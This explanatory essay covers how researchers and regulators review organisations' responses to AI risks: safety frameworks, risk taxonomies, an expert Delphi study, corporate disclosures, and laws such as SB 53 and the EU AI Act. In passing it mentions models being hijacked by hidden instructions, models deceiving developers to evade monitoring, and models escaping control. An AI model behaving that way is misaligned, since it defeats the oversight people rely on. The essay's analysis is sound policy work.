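# Reviewing and benchmarking how organisations respond to AI risks

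## What counts as a response to AI risk, and what a public benchmark of it measures

Companies that build AI, and the many more that use it, publish a good deal about its risks. Developers issue policies on how they test and restrict their most capable models. Banks, retailers and manufacturers mention AI in the risk sections of their annual reports. Researchers and advocacy groups collect these documents and compare the organisations that published them. A public benchmark is a published comparison of organisations on the same measures.

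In this field, "benchmark" can also mean a test of an AI model. Gray Swan, a safety start-up, runs seventeen such benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One measures how often an attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the text it processes, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. People who benchmark organisations work mostly from text. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that neither regulators nor researchers can inspect how a company manages the risks of its own systems, so what the company publishes is one of the few signals available.

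A response here is anything an organisation does about an AI risk, from admitting that the risk exists to reducing the harm. Much of the difficulty in reviewing responses comes from the breadth of this definition.

### Where the documents come from

In July 2023 the US government obtained eight voluntary pledges from several AI companies. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find weaknesses, and to examine cyber capabilities, among other things. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial test results. Pledges about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation on the same matters came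 into force.

A few months later, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, several developers published safety policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. Safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from their most capable models, therefore existed before the industry as a whole had promised to write them.

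That promise came at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, among them Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and those without a framework undertook to publish one, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, is fairly specific about content. Each signatory would:

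- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
- explain how it would find and apply mitigations (measures to lower the likelihood or severity of a harm) that keep the risk within those thresholds;
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model at all.

The document also says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is about the closest it comes to inviting outside review.

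More organisations had joined by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that twelve companies had published. By then, the European Union and California had begun to base legal reporting duties on such documents. The White House Accord of September 2026 is again voluntary. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, its six signatories, all American, accept internal controls, a team to oversee those controls, an assessment by an outside party and a board committee to receive the reports. An outside assessment would be better evidence than a company's own account, but as described it goes to the board, and the public may never read it.

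All of this concerns developers. Large companies in general have no common framework for what to report about AI risks or where to report it, and Saeri and colleagues describe their reporting as scattered across document types, formats and vocabularies.

### Five levels of response

An organisation can acknowledge a risk, commit to doing something about it, put a measure in place, show that the measure works, and reduce the harm. Evidence that it has done one of these is not evidence that it has done the next. The steps are easiest to tell apart for a single risk, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, in which someone uses a model to write malicious code, find flaws in software or run an intrusion. A developer has to worry that its own model will help an attacker, while a bank has to worry about being the target.

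For example, the developer Google made an unusually precise acknowledgement of a risk in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. A passage that Saeri and colleagues reproduce names models assisting in a cyberattack as a risk and defines a capability level at which a model could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. As a Seoul signatory, Google has also made a commitment not to deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep a severe risk below the threshold.

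Commitments need close reading because a company can promise to test a model without promising to act on the results. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the 2023 pledges left open how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could red-team for cyber capabilities, find alarming ones, and release the model anyway without breaking its red-teaming pledge.

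Implementation means that the measure is running. For a developer, this might be a filter on requests and answers, monitoring of how customers use the model, or security controls that stop a thief from copying the model. Promised measures are not always implemented. Four major developers agreed around the Bletchley summit to open their systems to government testers before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

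To show that a filter works, the developer would have to test it, for example by sending the model a large set of attack requests with the filter on and then off, and publishing how often the attacks succeeded each time. Companies sometimes publish such evidence. In one passage that Saeri and colleagues collected, from a 2025 report, Microsoft describes red-team tests in which a model inferred sensitive attributes from users' voices on 27% of prompts. Instructing the model not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4%. The passage gives the privacy risk, the measure and its effect, but this is still the company's own test, and a determined attacker may try things the testers did not think of.

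Harm reduction would mean fewer or less damaging cyberattacks than there would otherwise have been. Even an excellent filter may not achieve this, because an attacker it blocks can try another model.

JPMorgan Chase warned in its annual report for 2024 that increasingly sophisticated AI "poses a greater risk of identity fraud". A year later, National Bank of Canada was more specific, listing synthetic identities, impersonation through deepfakes and automated phishing. Saeri and colleagues include both passages in their collection and classify them as fraud rather than cyberattack, though the two overlap, since tricking an employee out of a password by phishing is a common way into a network. Under either category, both passages are acknowledgements, but they differ from Google's because each bank is warning its shareholders about harm to itself, while Google was writing about harm its product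 might do to others.

The rest of the bank example is hypothetical. The bank would make a commitment if it published a policy that it will not make large transfers on a voice instruction alone. It would implement the policy when every call centre followed it. It would show that the policy works if an outside team called using cloned voices and the bank reported how many of those calls its staff caught. It would reduce harm if customers and the bank lost less than they would have without the policy.

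Suppose criminals make 100 fraud attempts against a bank in one year and it stops 90, then they make 200 the next year and it stops 180. The bank's control is as effective as before, stopping 90% of attempts, but the number of successful frauds has doubled from 10 to 20. Someone looking only at losses would conclude that the bank had got worse at stopping fraud.

### What public documents can show, and what they miss

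Documents are good evidence of acknowledgement and commitment, because both are statements. They provide less evidence of the later stages of a response. Developers can provide some through system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. Deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own products or operations, seldom have an equivalent.

| Level | Where public evidence may turn up | What it leaves open |
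|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Annual reports, policies, safety frameworks | Whether the company does anything about the risk |
| Commitment | Safety frameworks, signed pledges | Whether the company keeps its word |
| Implementation | System cards, transparency reports | Whether the measure runs as described, and wherever it should |
| Showing that it works | Published tests, outside evaluations | Whether the result holds against real attackers |
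| Harm reduction | Incident records, loss figures | How much of any change is the company's doing |

A count of public acknowledgements is a sound measure of public acknowledgement, but only a proxy for whether companies recognise and manage the risk. Saeri and colleagues identify two ways this proxy fails. A company may manage a risk without disclosing it, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage, or it may describe a risk without any genuine effort to manage it, as a form of symbolic compliance.

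Organisations have better reasons to withhold details of their controls than to leave a risk unacknowledged. A bank that published the exact signs by which it spots a cloned voice would help the cloners. The Seoul signatories likewise reserved the right to withhold details whose publication would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. But Saeri and colleagues argue that a company can state that a risk is relevant without describing its defences, and this seems right, because an attacker learns nothing useful from such a statement. A reviewer can therefore infer more from a missing acknowledgement than from a missing account of controls. A missing acknowledgement still doesn't prove neglect, since the company may have judged the risk too small to mention, or the reviewer may have failed to find the document.

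Some of the missing evidence exists, but only regulators can read it. Financial companies in the EU, for instance, must report major IT incidents to their regulators, and these could include AI-assisted intrusions. The reports help a bank's supervisor, but nobody else can use them to compare that bank with its peers.

The opposite error, crediting a company with more than it does, often comes from vague reporting. Saeri and colleagues tried to match reported mitigations to risks and found that companies seldom name the risk a mitigation addresses. "Human oversight" might be a control against fraud or discrimination, or it might not describe an actual control at all. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, which covers what companies have documented and may not reflect what they do in practice.

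### Descriptions, scores, grades and rankings

Reviewers can do four different things with the same evidence, one of which is to describe it. A description of the JPMorgan sentence records only that the bank acknowledged AI-enabled fraud in its report for 2024.

A score requires a rubric, a written rule for how many points each kind of evidence earns. Suppose the rubric gives one point for naming the risk, two for naming a control against it and three for publishing a test of that control. On this sentence alone, the bank scores one out of three, and anyone with the sentence and the rubric can check the score.

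In grading by judgement, reviewers read everything the bank has published on the subject and decide on a grade, such as a C. A ranking gives the bank's position among the organisations reviewed, such as fourth out of ten.

Each step gives the reader a quicker answer but leaves something out. With a description, the reader still has to decide whether the response is any good. With a score, whoever wrote the rubric has already decided that, for example by making a control worth two points rather than five. Expert graders can notice that an impressive commitment has little substance, which a points rule may miss, but the reader then has to trust the graders. A ranking discards the distances between companies. If three companies score 80, 79 and 30, they are simply listed first, second and third. A company can also move up the list without improving if another gets worse.

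Three projects serve as recurring examples. Saeri and colleagues at the MIT AI Risk Initiative look at 200 large companies and describe which of 24 AI risks they acknowledge in public. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI score twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside reviewers grade nine AI companies, largely on public material (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

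In practice the forms overlap. The Future of Life Institute converts its letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and the press can then use those numbers to rank companies.

Which form is useful depends on the reader. A regulator wants to know whether a framework meets a particular legal requirement, and which gaps new rules might fill. It needs the description or the score on each criterion, because the top-ranked company in a weak field may still fall short of the law. Investors want to know how exposed a company is to AI-related risk, and a comparison with its competitors helps, provided they can see how the total score was reached.

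Stelling and colleagues note that a customer, such as a bank that builds a developer's model into its own service, may inherit operational and liability risks with it. A good grade for the developer gives some reassurance about how that company governs itself, but it does not certify how safely a particular model performs in use, so the bank would also want model benchmarks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly advises treating the index as a benchmark of vendor governance and not as a product ranking.

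The evidence that employees pay attention to public evaluations is indirect. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies respond to public evaluation particularly where their reputation affects hiring, which suggests that staff and applicants pay some attention. Someone weighing a job offer will probably look at the overall grade and perhaps at one or two domains. Researchers have the most use for the raw description, because they can recode the passages under a different rule, and because a gap at every company may mean that nobody yet knows how to fill it. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, auditors and companies' own risk staff also use such material, and the risk staff use it mainly for internal risk assessments and for building their own lists of risks and controls.

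## Choosing the risks, the organisations and the standard

Before reading any documents, reviewers have to choose which AI risks to look for, which measures to count as a response, which organisations to compare and what to expect of each. These choices limit what they can find. If fraud is missing from the list of risks, JPMorgan gets no credit for warning about identity fraud. A hospital will look negligent if reviewers expect it to do a model developer's job.

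### The list of risks

The MIT team takes its list of risks from the AI Risk Repository, a public database. Peter Slattery and colleagues built it from existing frameworks (documents that list or classify AI risks) and assigned each risk to the category that fitted it best. The Repository now covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and most of the risks fit into 24 subdomains, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

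| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
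| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Competitive dynamics means that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Multi-agent risks arise when several AI systems interact.

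Slattery and colleagues meant the subdomains to be mutually exclusive, but some overlap in practice. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what a model can do, whether harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both. A company that discusses this danger once may therefore get credit for one risk or two, depending on the reviewer's rule.

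A reviewer could instead keep a short list of catastrophic risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and misalignment. This leaves more time for each company. Checking 200 companies for 24 risks takes 4,800 judgements, even if each is only a yes or a no. Applying SaferAI's 65 criteria to twelve safety frameworks takes 780, so its reviewers can examine each one much more closely. A long list also makes simple counts misleading, because a company that acknowledges toxic content and environmental harm gets the same total as one that acknowledges weapons and misalignment. Even 24 categories are coarse. Saeri and colleagues point out that "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing an off-the-shelf tool.

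The short list misses most of the harms that ordinary companies can cause. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of the AI governance company Trustible, told TechTarget that a model could resist every kind of attack and still be the wrong tool for deciding which job applicant to hire. An employer using such a model might have nothing to report on weapons or misalignment.

Still, some items on the long list apply to few companies. It is hard to know what a retailer should say about governance failure, meaning the failure of regulation to keep pace with AI. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery described competitive dynamics to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A developer can say how it resists competitive pressure to cut corners, but a retailer's silence on the subject means very little.

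### The list of responses

Reviewers also need to decide what counts as doing something about a risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 mitigations extracted from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a California bill and a draft EU code of practice. The team tried using language models to extract the mitigations, but the models sometimes missed some, merged several into one or made them up, so people did the final extraction and classification.

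The team began by grouping the mitigations from four documents. It tried sorting them by the risk they address and by who carries them out, among other ways. It settled on a mixture of two principles: the stage in an AI system's life at which a measure applies, and whether the measure acts on the technology or on people. It then tried the grouping on a new document, adjusted it for whatever did not fit, and went through this cycle three times in total. The resulting AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories, which hold 815 of the 831 mitigations. The examples in the table come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*

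| Category | Subcategories | Mitigations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 7 | 248 | Power to veto a model's deployment |
| Technical and security | 4 | 101 | A filter on what goes into and comes out of a model |
| Operational process | 6 | 295 | A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws |
| Transparency and accountability | 6 | 171 | Sharing intelligence about cyber threats |

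A developer worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks could use all four. For example, it could pay outsiders to look for ways round the filter and give a safety committee the power to stop the release if the outsiders found too many.

The counts depend heavily on which documents the team chose. NIST's guidance on generative AI and a UK government paper together supplied 373 mitigations, or 45% of the total. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 *AI Safety Index* supplied another 87, so using the taxonomy to judge whether that index covers the right things partly means comparing the index with itself. Saeri and colleagues also warn against treating frequency as importance, since measures that appear rarely may still matter a great deal. Staged deployment, in which a developer first releases a model to a few users, accounts for only eight mitigations.

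"Risk management" is the least helpful label. All 13 documents mention it, and the 125 mitigations under it range from formal hazard analysis to checking a supplier before buying a generative AI system. An earlier version of the study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), warns that organisations could describe almost anything they do about AI risks as risk management. A reviewer who gives a point for the phrase will give it to nearly every organisation, so it is better to record the specific action.

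Many of the mitigations are also not linked to a stated risk, and neither are most of those in company reports. Four of the 13 documents do not link mitigations to risks, and another two link them only implicitly.

The taxonomy fits developers of advanced AI better than their customers, because most of the 13 documents are about developers. The team left out documents in languages other than English, did not look for sector-specific measures, and did not assess how well the mitigations work or what they cost. A hospital that rents a model from a developer cannot protect the developer's copy from theft, but it can train its doctors to question the model's output. If a reviewer treats all 23 subcategories as a checklist, the hospital will fail on several for which it is not responsible.

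### What 272 experts judged

The MIT team ran a Delphi study to find out which risks matter most and who should deal with them. In this method, researchers question experts anonymously over several rounds, show them each other's answers and reasons, and let them revise their own. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. For most questions, the experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of experts available per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

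For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The middle level, "substantial" harm, could mean 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" could mean up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of at least $100 billion. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and to democratic norms.

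Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 allows a mean severity to be calculated for each risk, but quite different opinions can produce the same mean. Suppose one expert puts 80 points on "minor" (level 2) and 20 on "catastrophic" (level 5). The mean is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. Another expert, who sees no chance of a catastrophe, puts 40 points on "minor" and 60 on "substantial" (level 3), which also gives 2.6. The study therefore reports the probability of catastrophe as well.

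If organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the risks with the highest mean severity are dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 3.49 each. Power centralisation (3.47) and false information (3.44) are nearly tied with them. The probabilities of catastrophe differ more, from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate was at least 10%. The categories overlap, so these probabilities cannot be added into an overall chance of catastrophe, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

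The experts also considered a scenario in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% probability of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. A reviewer who tried to cover catastrophes by assessing only weapons, dangerous capabilities and misalignment would miss three of these five.

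The experts then rated the vulnerability of each of 14 sectors from 1 to 5. They rated information (which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security as the most vulnerable. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hotels and restaurants, manufacturing, and the arts had medians of 2 to 3.

The experts rated the responsibility of seven roles, considering whether each ought to act, whether it can, and how much it contributes to the harm. General-purpose developers, which build models for many uses, received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. So did governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts rated deployers' responsibility as moderate to high for many risks. Members of the public affected by AI received median ratings of 2 to 3, although the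 experts put them among the most vulnerable.

Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale. The study counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median. Among the ratings of how vulnerable each role is, 81% of those with a median of 5 met this test, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The gap appeared even though the test is harder to pass at 5, where only answers of 4 and 5 count, than at 3, where answers from 2 to 4 count. The ratings of responsibility showed a similar pattern, so a reviewer has firmer grounds for demanding a lot from developers than for deciding how much to ask of those rated in the middle of the scale.

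### What to expect of a developer, a hospital and a retailer

To turn these ratings into expectations, a reviewer has to identify each organisation's role. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for NIST, Thompson classes OpenAI as a general-purpose developer, JPMorgan as a deployer when it uses AI to detect fraud, and Microsoft's Azure as an infrastructure provider because it supplies computing power. He also compares each role's responsibility with its vulnerability, and suggests that organisations with high responsibility and low vulnerability may underinvest in safety. If reviewers expected most from the most vulnerable organisations, they would ask too little of those best placed to act.

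A model developer is therefore expected to address the widest range of risks. It should address weapons and cyberattacks because its model could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it bears much of the responsibility for everyday risks such as discrimination because it chooses how to train and test the model.

A hospital is usually a deployer or a user, and the health care ratings highlight privacy, discrimination and overreliance. One expert gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function. Some versions overestimate how well the kidneys work in certain groups of patients, so those patients are less likely to receive a transplant. A hospital may be unable to rebuild such a tool, but it can check how the tool performs on its own patients.

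The sector ratings are less helpful for a retailer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts shops in the same sector as transport companies and utilities, so the same rating covers a clothes shop and a power station. It makes more sense to ask what the retailer uses AI for, such as handling returns through a chatbot or screening job applicants.

The experts did not say which measures each role should take, so the ones in this table are only illustrations.

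| Risk | Model developer | Hospital | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Test whether the model can help an attacker, and restrict or withhold it if so | Be able to treat patients if an attack disables its systems | Protect payment systems and customer accounts |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | Publish how accuracy differs between groups | Check the tool on its own patients | Check software that screens job applicants |
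| False information and overreliance | Publish error rates and warn against unsuitable uses | Have a clinician check AI advice | Correct what its chatbot gets wrong about refunds |

Some of the experts would have assigned responsibility differently. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that a manufacturer held responsible for every stabbing would end up selling only blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements over responsibility are largely about values, so better data would not resolve them. The make-up of the panel may matter, since only nine of the experts said they worked for a frontier AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

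### Whether expert opinion is a good enough standard

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there are hardly any. Cybercrime has a record of losses, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that there are no historical figures for how often misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation occur. The experts surveyed may also overestimate the risks, because they chose to answer a survey about AI risk and rated the risks they specialise in. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

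The severity scale makes the probabilities even harder to interpret. It counts either a $100 billion loss or a million deaths as catastrophic. Some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so an expert who thinks about money may rate a risk "catastrophic" much sooner than one who thinks about lives. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, but the forecasting question they cite is about a different event, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

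These are good reasons not to treat 21.5% as a measured probability, but a reviewer can decide what to ask of companies without a precise one. Slattery told Burnham that the study shows experts think these harms deserve attention now, not that the harms will definitely happen. Even if the experts have overestimated the danger tenfold, a 2% chance of catastrophe within five years would still justify asking a developer how it tests for dangerous capabilities. Waiting for base rates would mean ignoring any catastrophe that has not happened yet. Counting past incidents would not give a reliable probability either, because most harm from AI goes unreported, as Thompson notes.

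Expert opinion can support a broad expectation, such as that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, but it is too imprecise to support fine distinctions. Only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth risks, so a reviewer would have little reason to give the first more weight. The order also depends on what the experts were asked. Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. A reviewer of hospitals who kept only the top ten risks would drop overreliance under the severity ranking but keep it under the other, even though health care is highly vulnerable to it. Running the comparison with each ranking would show whether the choice affects the result.

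### Which organisations to include

Choosing companies by market value is convenient because share prices are public. This method includes banks, retailers and other large businesses that use AI, but it excludes developers that are not publicly traded, however capable their models. The MIT review of 200 large companies includes Google and Microsoft, but Thompson lists frontier developers among the groups the team still hopes to cover.

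It also leaves out public hospitals and government bodies. In the Delphi study, the national security sector consists of the armed forces, so one of the three most vulnerable sectors contains no companies. Other sectors may have too few large companies to compare, and Thompson's chart of responses by sector omits sectors with fewer than five companies in the sample.

Choosing the developers of the most capable models fits the experts' view of who is most responsible. But this rule excludes the hospital and the retailer, as well as specialised developers such as Thompson's example, Zest AI, which makes software for deciding on loans. Such a model might rank far from the top in general capability and still affect whether thousands of people can borrow money. The reviewer also has to decide which test of capability to use and where to set the cutoff, and may not know about models that a company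 keeps for internal use.

Reviewers who choose companies that signed a pledge can judge them against that promise, but they leave out the companies that refused to sign, which may be the ones that most need scrutiny. Choosing only companies with a published safety framework also leaves out signatories without one. The Seoul commitments initially had sixteen signatories, and SaferAI scored twelve frameworks, so its results omit at least four signatories. A signatory that published nothing arguably deserves a zero, but under this approach it gets no score.

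None of these rules selects regulators, although the experts gave governance actors about as much responsibility as developers. For companies and other deployers, a reviewer can combine the rules, for example by including every developer above some level of capability, every signatory, and the largest organisations in each vulnerable sector, whether or not they are publicly traded. Developers and deployers would then need separate tables, because an average across both groups would depend mostly on how many of each the reviewer had picked.

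## Collecting the evidence

After choosing which risks and companies to cover, a reviewer must decide which documents to read, and this decision can change the result. In *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a 2025 paper for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell searched the formal reports of 50 large companies. They found that 32 of the companies discussed AI's effects on fairness or bias somewhere in those reports, but only 18 did so in their financial reports. A reviewer who read only the financial reports would have wrongly recorded the other 14 as not discussing the subject.

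| Source | Who writes it | How often | Legal risk for the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Irregularly, though California now requires a yearly review | Fines in California for a large developer that breaks its own framework |
| System card | The developer | With each major model | Fines in California for false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Annual report or securities filing | The company and its lawyers | Yearly | Lawsuits by investors, action by financial regulators |
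| Report to a government | The company | On a schedule, or after an incident | Fines |
| Questionnaire | The company, answering someone else's questions | Usually yearly | Usually slight |
| Journalism and whistleblowing | Reporters, current and former staff | Unpredictably | Defamation suits for reporters, retaliation against staff |

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment until January 2026, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came into force. The law covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires those with revenue above $500 million a year, including their affiliates' revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

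The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its own models internally. But the law doesn't set the thresholds. A developer with a vague framework therefore has less to comply with than one with a precise framework, which may encourage developers to be vague. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have a limited basis for judging whether current practices are adequate. Reviewers should record the exact wording of each commitment, because a commitment such as "we may consider delaying deployment" is almost impossible to break, unlike "we will not deploy".

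The fine is also small. For any company large enough to face it, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

System cards can show more than frameworks because they describe what a developer did with a particular model. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's publication rules, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A system card can serve as that report. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

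These are only summaries, so a developer can report that a model stayed below a threshold without publishing the test questions or saying how hard the testers tried. The duty begins when a company makes a model available to others, so models it keeps for its own use are left out. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve weapons, a model escaping control, or certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. This definition excludes harms such as a hiring tool rejecting qualified applicants, so a reviewer using the MIT list of 24 risks can't expect a legally required report to cover most of them.

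SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and large developers can't stay silent on subjects their frameworks must cover. The worry seems more justified for interviews and blog posts, where a company has no duty to say anything.

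### Annual reports and securities filings

For companies that don't build frontier models, annual reports are often the best place to start. Companies listed in the United States file one each year with a section on the risks to the business, on Form 10-K or, if they are foreign, usually on Form 20-F. Investors can sue over materially misleading statements, and it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a risk it has already warned about, so lawyers have good reason to list anything that might go wrong.

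The Partnership on AI results fit this explanation. Of the 50 companies, 42 mentioned the risk of breaking laws or regulations on AI, and 40 mentioned cybersecurity breaches, data loss or system failures. Allison-Hope and colleagues take the high numbers as a sign that companies are protecting themselves against the risk of non-disclosure. Only 16 companies discussed the effects of AI on jobs, 15 discussed its environmental harm, and three discussed its effects on national or global security.

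Part of this difference comes from the rules on what belongs in a report. Companies have to disclose information that is "material", meaning that leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the report's main readers. These readers are investors and lenders for a financial report, and include governments, academics and civil society groups for a sustainability report. A company could therefore leave a serious harm to the public out of its financial report if the harm is unlikely to affect its finances. But in practice many financial reports covered effects on society, and many sustainability reports promoted the business value of AI, so a reviewer has to read both.

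Allison-Hope and colleagues chose 25 technology companies and 25 from other industries, including banks, retailers, carmakers and health care companies. They read more than 200 reports and policies, probably over 10,000 pages. They counted a topic as covered if a report contained relevant language, however brief, and included borderline cases. This makes the counts generous, although they acknowledge they may also have missed some passages.

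Many of the mentions counted had little detail. Companies often listed bias or privacy as a risk without saying how likely or severe it was, or what they planned to do about it. Sometimes they mentioned AI only in a phrase like "such as AI". They gave almost no figures on AI's effects on people. Some referred to their system cards in formal reports, but none of the reports included the cards' findings. Forty companies mentioned gains in efficiency or productivity, but only 14 mentioned the cost of using AI responsibly.

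Technology companies published more than the others. For example, 22 of the 25 technology companies stated a commitment to responsible AI, compared with 10 of the 25 other companies. But even similar companies in the same industry differed widely in what they reported and where. Developers that are not publicly traded may not file annual reports, so this source is missing for some of the companies that matter most.

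### Reports to governments

The table shows the main legal duties for developers of the most capable models as of October 2026, and how much of the resulting material the public can read.

| Law | What the public can read | What goes to officials | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
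| EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | A summary of training data, and sometimes summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation on request, serious incident reports and, from signatories of the Code of Practice, full safety frameworks and model reports | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |

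In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This partly fills the gap left by system cards, but only for officials, because the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

Incident reports are exempt too. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only incidents that have already done harm. For example, stealing a copy of a model doesn't count if nobody is hurt. Deception by a model to get round its developer's monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

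From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The office will combine and anonymise them, so readers may learn how many there were but won't be able to link any to a particular company.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used for training, with some exemptions for research. The summary helps answer questions about copyright or privacy but contains little about how the provider manages dangerous capabilities. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

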